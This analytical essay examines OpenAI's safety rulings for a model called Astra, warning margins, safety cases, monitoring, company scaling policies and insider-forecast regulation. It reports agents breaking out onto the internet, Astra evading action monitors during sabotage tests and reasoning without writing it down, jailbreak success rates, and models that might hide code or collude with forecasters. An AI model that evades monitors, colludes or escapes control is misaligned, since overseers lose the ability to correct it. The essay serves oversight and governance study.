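If OpenAI had required proof that Astra was Critical, the company could have used Irregular's result to justify a lower rating. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the developer has to apply the stricter safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold.

In one of OpenAI's biology tests for the lower High level, Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, or 63%, against a threshold of 80%. It refused or only partly answered many of the others, and if OpenAI counts all of those as correct, the score rises to 90%. The test therefore can't establish that Astra is below the threshold, even though the 63% score would support that claim on its own. OpenAI uses the 90% as a cautious upper figure and treats Astra as High in biology.

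This approach suits severe harms, where even a small probability justifies preparing. But OpenAI has not said how small the probability must be before it considers a level ruled out. It treats every test result as a lower bound, so no test can rule out a capability completely. In biology, it accepted four scores below preliminary thresholds as enough to rule out the Critical level. It may have good reasons for deciding differently in cybersecurity, where Astra scored near the top of several tests, but a stated probability would let outsiders check that it applies the same standard in both fields.

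A cautious rule also has drawbacks when the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation being monitored. It also warned customers that the safeguards on Astra would sometimes stop legitimate work.

### Whether the warning came early enough

The warning gave OpenAI time to prepare for Astra's release, but it came too late to secure the model's development. OpenAI had nearly four weeks between August 7 and the start of the release to strengthen its protections. But Astra already existed, and staff were using it in work that did not meet the new controls. Eleven days after the warning, OpenAI said a significant number of tasks were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

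OpenAI's policy called for earlier action. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical threshold need extra safeguards during development, and staff should start work on safeguards when a system seems likely to cross a threshold. By the end of May, the company had evidence that its agents could break out onto the internet. If it had treated this as a sign that the next model might be Critical, it would have had about ten more weeks to act.

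The policy also left its most important part, the safeguards for a Critical model, unfinished. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model got that far. A critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on August 18. It therefore had to work out the safeguards for a Critical model when it already had a model that might be one. It stopped some work and let other work continue under stricter controls, and outsiders had no earlier standard for judging whether those controls were enough.

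Cyber ability increases in steps, with each new model, so to be ready for a large step a developer has to prepare for the next model before testing it. On an internal test of breaking out of restricted software, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against 1 of 22 targets and Astra against 10. Smooth growth would have required only a modest safety margin. OpenAI restarted its largest training run 21 days after the warning. If cyber ability grew smoothly and doubled every 89 days, a warning level about 15% below the threshold would have covered that delay.

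### What replaces an inability argument

Clymer and colleagues describe three arguments that a system capable of causing a catastrophe is safe to use. The control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system tried to cause it. The trustworthiness argument is that the system would not try to cause harm. The deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. OpenAI mainly used the first two for Astra.

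OpenAI relies on refusals, automatic filters and restricted access to guard against malicious users. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of succeeding, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Refusals alone would therefore not stop a persistent attacker, so the safety case also depends on the filters and access restrictions.

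OpenAI built a test for misbehaviour by the model itself, using the hardest ExploitGym tasks and adding decoy targets outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI later cautioned in the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically.

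Monitoring also depends on an inability argument, because it works only if the model can't evade the monitor. This argument is also getting weaker. AISI measured models' 50% time horizons on mathematics problems solved without written reasoning, and found that they rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. That is about three doublings in one generation, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning would miss whatever the model can work out without writing it down. In some of OpenAI's tests, Astra was told to carry out sabotage and evaded even monitors that could see its actions.

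In November 2026, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases, which are arguments of this kind, and now required a safety review before a model could move from training to internal use or from internal use to release. It trains its leading models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards.

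A model that passes the Critical level can still be released, but the developer has to decide who may use it and under what supervision. On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model with that rating, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

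### Margins in company policies

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set a numerical safety margin. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the warning level and the dangerous level. If a model fell just short of the warning level in one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level while the testers worked.

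Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) took a similar approach. It called for "early warning evaluations" that would raise an alert before a model reached a critical capability level, with an adequate buffer. The first version did not specify the size of that buffer, but it aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

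Both schedules assume that dangerous abilities grow with effective compute. This assumption is harder to apply now that so much ability comes from reinforcement learning, because there is no agreed way to convert that training into effective compute. OpenAI's framework avoids the problem by leaving the timing of tests and the size of the margin to judgement, but this makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a test is overdue.

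A margin also protects people only if the developer acts when it runs out. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. The revised policy relies more on published risk reports and plans for improving safety. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. This argument has some force, but any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use it.

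OpenAI has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit the race to some extent, although OpenAI would itself judge whether it had met them.

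OpenAI has also called for shared rules under which developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before their models pass each new level of capability. It suggests that developers first prove their models' monitorability, and that progress be measured partly by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss (a loss of 2.02 gives a perplexity of about 7.5). Developers can predict loss before a large training run, so they could know in advance that a model would cross a perplexity threshold. But perplexity, like loss, is a poor guide to particular abilities such as breaking into a server.

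### Forecasting as a legal duty

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than company policies by requiring dated forecasts. Companies that sign it must define tiers of risk and estimate when they will develop a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail.

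These are the right elements, but the code doesn't set the size of the margin. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which it helps companies follow, is binding. Companies submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish them in full, so the public may not be able to compare the forecasts with what happens. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires large developers to publish how they set and assess capability thresholds, but not to publish a dated forecast. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit both sets of rules.

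### Insider forecasts as a trigger for regulation

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using forecasts of disaster to decide when an AI developer must pause. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting systems with read-only access to each leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer carried on as planned. If the probability passed a set level, the developer would have to pause. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

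Abaluck wants each forecast to be precise enough to settle a bet. One example is a forecast of whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 1, 2029, if OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 by a certain date without specified safeguards. The forecast must also include a definition of the part the model has to play for an incident to count.

Unlike with ordinary thresholds, regulators could act before anyone had demonstrated the dangerous capability. The Hugging Face incident supports both having access inside the company and having someone outside it make the decision, because OpenAI's staff saw warning signs beforehand and let the work continue.

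AI forecasters may not be good enough yet. Abaluck finds that the best language models now predict events about as well as the median member of the public, but not as well as superforecasters. He therefore wants human superforecasters to supplement the models until the models match them. Matching superforecasters may be too low a standard for predicting AI capabilities, since they have underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts have.

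Matching human forecasters on ordinary questions would also be weak evidence that a system can forecast disasters. Abaluck would check the systems on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents. But a system that predicts release dates well could still be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of a catastrophe. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent forecasts without a disaster, which is too many to wait for.

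Developers and their models would have reasons to interfere. A company might hide research notes to avoid a pause, and Abaluck proposes penalties up to criminal liability for serious concealment. A model might hide code from the forecasting systems or collude with them. He suggests using forecasting systems from several sources and not telling developers which ones, but accepts that concealment by models probably can't be prevented entirely. Giving the systems this access is also a risk, because they would hold the secrets of every leading developer. They would have to run without outside connections and release only probabilities and sealed records for regulators, and such isolation can fail, as the July attack showed.

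Someone also has to choose the level of risk that triggers a pause. Abaluck thinks a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly call for immediate action, but he leaves the right level for later work. Whether a pause is triggered could also depend on how regulators combine several risks. Suppose the trigger is 10% and there are three independent dangers, each with a 4% probability. If regulators look only at the largest risk, which is one rule Abaluck suggests, there is no pause. If they look at the chance of at least one of the three disasters, which is 11.5%, there is.
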